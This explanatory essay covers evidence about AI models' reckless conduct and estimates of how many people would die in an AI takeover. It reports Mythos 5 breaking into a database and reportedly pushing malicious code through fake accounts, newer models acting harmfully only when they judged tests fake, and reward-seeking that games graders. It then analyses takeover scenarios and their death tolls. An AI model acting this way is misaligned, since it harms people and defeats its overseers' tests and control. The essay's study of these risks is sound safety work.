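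Training choices seem to explain part of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on early tasks meant to teach it to respect limits. It chose the other because employees found it more usable, and the company now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind was less inclined to explain away evidence. This suggests that developers can reduce recklessness without making a model less capable. It also means that a future model's behaviour will depend on decisions companies make under commercial pressure, and those decisions can't be predicted from the behaviour of today's models.

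The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said that their surroundings were fake. Researchers usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well when it suspects a test. If the models were right about their surroundings, their actions would have hurt nobody, and they might behave better in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because a model may give an invalid reason for believing that nobody is real.

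Good results on safety tests will become less informative if reward-seeking grows, because a capable reward-seeker would do well on any test whose grader it understood. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies use more reinforcement learning, since working out what graders reward is useful in many tasks. Their evidence comes mainly from one training run, so the forecast is uncertain, but the reasoning applies to any developer that trains models on many automatically graded tasks.

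Tests before release can also miss rare behaviour. If a model did something disastrous once in every million runs, a company that tested it 10,000 times would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over 481 million runs, the behaviour would occur about 480 times. Anthropic searched that many transcripts after the incidents and found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about. Anthropic had no warning of those four from its tests before release, partly because no test had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

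The largest gap in the evidence is that it comes from models with limited power. Mythos 5 could break into a database, but it had no prospect of controlling a country, let alone surviving without people. Its conduct can't show what a model would do if it expected to win a war, or if sparing people meant giving up a galaxy. A stronger model could be more careful, because it would understand its situation better and make fewer mistakes about what is real, but it could also find more ways to complete a task while leaving other people worse off. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the faults behind the incidents, but it regards making extremely powerful models reliably safe as an unsolved problem.

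## Estimates of how many people would die if AI took over

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on these arguments in notes for Redwood Research. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction, and expected deaths would be about 50% of the people alive at the time. The 50% is an average over possible outcomes, so even odds between everyone dying and nobody dying would give the same figure. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, but expects most deaths to come in the first few years.

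These figures are judgements, because nobody has seen an AI takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and one reader of Greenblatt's notes doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number at all. The calculation still helps show which guesses the answer depends on.

### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

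Greenblatt considers three causes of death, starting with the AIs' industrial growth. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared a little or expected someone to pay them for it. There is about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore

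0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. Greenblatt then makes two small adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly, which lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to grow quickly. That leaves a chance of about 25% that growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Growth would kill about 30% of people on average.

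The AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that it would amount to killing them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

The last cause is the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way. If growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the three causes are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding extinction is

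0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78.

The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so expected deaths are

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

In a later comment on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic, putting the chance that growth would kill more than half of humanity at about 35% and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

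### Which guess matters most

The commenter who doubted that an AI would care about people after a takeover put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. Most of the commenter's estimate came from possible trade with aliens. The commenter put the chance of concern left over from training at only about 1%.

The table shows how the estimate changes when one of Greenblatt's guesses changes and the others stay the same. It assumes that the three causes are independent and that a disaster which kills many people, but not everyone, kills 70% of humanity.

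| Change to Greenblatt's guesses | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| A slight motive is 10–15% likely instead of 85% | 52–54% | 80–82% |
| A slight motive is 85% likely but fails 80% of the time | 50% | 78% |
| The AIs are twice as likely to want people dead | 26% | 54% |
| The takeover itself kills 75% of people on average instead of 25% | 22% | 83% |

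The second row probably understates the effect on the chance of extinction. It keeps Greenblatt's ratio, in which three out of five disasters caused by growth kill everyone. But Greenblatt also thinks that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone. If growth always caused extinction in those cases, the commenter's figure would give a 79–83% chance of extinction and expected deaths of 86–89%.

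The chance of extinction therefore depends mainly on whether the AIs have a strong enough motive to spare people. Doubt about whether the motive exists and doubt about its strength have nearly the same effect. One of Greenblatt's critics thinks the 20% chance of failure is backwards, because an AI that judges outcomes by adding up stars would by default let people die even if it cared about them slightly. Greenblatt replies that the estimate applies to AIs willing to spend perhaps a billionth of their resources on people.

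Expected deaths depend just as much on how violent the takeover is, and an AI's slight concern for humans would do little to prevent that violence. Greenblatt's 25% estimate rests partly on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Critics answer that coup leaders hold back because they want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, and that an AI with enough robots would have neither reason. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that mass killing would help an AI win. Greenblatt points out that early killings could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to build control slowly.

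Another critic suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with its surviving robots. Greenblatt thinks such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. Even if that is right, the AI might follow the war with other attacks, and Greenblatt accepts that a takeover could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people.

### Whether about half of humanity could die

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a more sharply divided forecast. He gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If it does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

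Part of the argument is that people would fight an AI whose industry was boiling the oceans, and would either defeat it or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to work until they suddenly fail. Hospitals, for instance, hold down deaths in a pandemic until they run out of room. Levin compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share.

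The point about resistance is strongest while people can still hurt the AI. The deaths Greenblatt attributes to growth mostly come later, when the AI has effectively all the power and would gain little safety by hunting down survivors. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because a crash subjects everyone on board to similar forces, whereas people are spread across a planet. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. But an AI trying to kill everyone could, unlike a plague, change its plans to reach the survivors.

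Replying to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a commenter named Linch likewise finds a death rate below 5% or above 95% more plausible than one around 35%, even in a very violent takeover. Someone with this view could still agree with Greenblatt that half of humanity would die on average, for example by giving equal odds to death rates of 2% and 98%.

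### Comparing estimates that answer different questions

Other estimates often quoted beside Greenblatt's start from different conditions. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Barnett puts the chance of human extinction at 5%, assuming only that AI transforms the world this century. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would almost certainly die if somebody built superintelligence, according to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. That review's own estimate is a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone.

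In the 2026 discussion of Hutchinson's post, the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that the human species would survive past 2100 if AI disempowered it at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs that people can no longer plausibly stop will want to eliminate humanity. He thinks it is 20% given how much companies now do for safety, and would be 50% if they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

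| Who | Assuming that | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Misaligned AIs take over | 25% for extinction; 50% expected deaths |
| Levin | Misaligned AIs take over | 89% expected deaths |
| Christiano | AIs take over | About 50% for billions of deaths |
| MacAskill | AI disempowers humanity | Perhaps 20% or less for extinction by 2100 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds superintelligence | Near certainty that everyone dies |
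| Alexander | AIs pass the point where people could stop them | 20% that the first such AIs want to eliminate humanity |
| Barnett | AI transforms the world this century | About 5% for extinction caused directly by misaligned AI |

Barnett's 5% looks far more optimistic than Greenblatt's 25%, but the two could agree. If a takeover had a 20% chance of happening once AI transformed the world, and a 25% chance of causing extinction when it did, the overall chance of extinction would be

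0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The estimates also depend on definitions. Greenblatt doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain power by making and largely honoring deals with people, so Greenblatt's figures would not cover the compromises Barnett hopes for. MacAskill's estimate is close to Greenblatt's for extinction, but it is about whether the species survives, which it could do even if billions of people died.

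The main disagreement in the table is between Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost inevitably lead to a takeover, and a takeover almost inevitably to death. Greenblatt and Christiano reject the second claim, and Barnett's low figure requires rejecting at least one of the two. Levin accepts much of the second claim but sees a good chance that no takeover occurs.

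### Whether the death toll should change decisions

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what most people do. Even if a takeover had a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of 90%, people would lose control of their future, and that future would probably be much worse. Christiano similarly considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. MacAskill adds that AIs would spread to the stars in nearly every future where they disempowered humanity, so work on AI safety is mainly about who guides that future.

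This is convincing for someone deciding whether a takeover is worth preventing, but less so for someone deciding how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. Suppose that building advanced AI now carried a 30% risk of takeover, and that waiting ten years would remove the risk. Suppose also that someone has a 20% chance of dying during the wait from a disease that the AI could have cured. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, building the AI now gives this person a 15% chance of dying, so they would do better not to wait. If it would kill 90%, their risk is 27%, and they would do better to wait.

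Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if the evidence does not support near-certain death, predicting it could frighten people into backing a cause they would otherwise care less about. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares replied that many people say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones, but would change their minds on reflection. He also denied that his warnings were misleading.

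Shulman is more convincing about what people care about now. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction. People who react this way have good reason to want to know whether a quoted risk refers to death, loss of political control or both. Christiano replies that the distinction matters less than it seems. He finds losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of death, and thinks people disagree far more about whether any of this could really happen.

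The expected death toll could also affect which dangers people work on. Hutchinson points out that human dictators usually have a use for living subjects, while a misaligned AI might not. This gives people who especially want to prevent extinction a reason to prioritize misaligned AI over the danger that a few people will use AI to seize power. That reason is weaker if an AI takeover would probably leave the species alive.

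Some precautions would save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance if one of several rogue AIs started a pandemic. Better defences against disease might save most of those people even if another AI later took over. Such defences would be worth much more if survivors could expect to live for decades under AI rule than if that AI would soon kill them.
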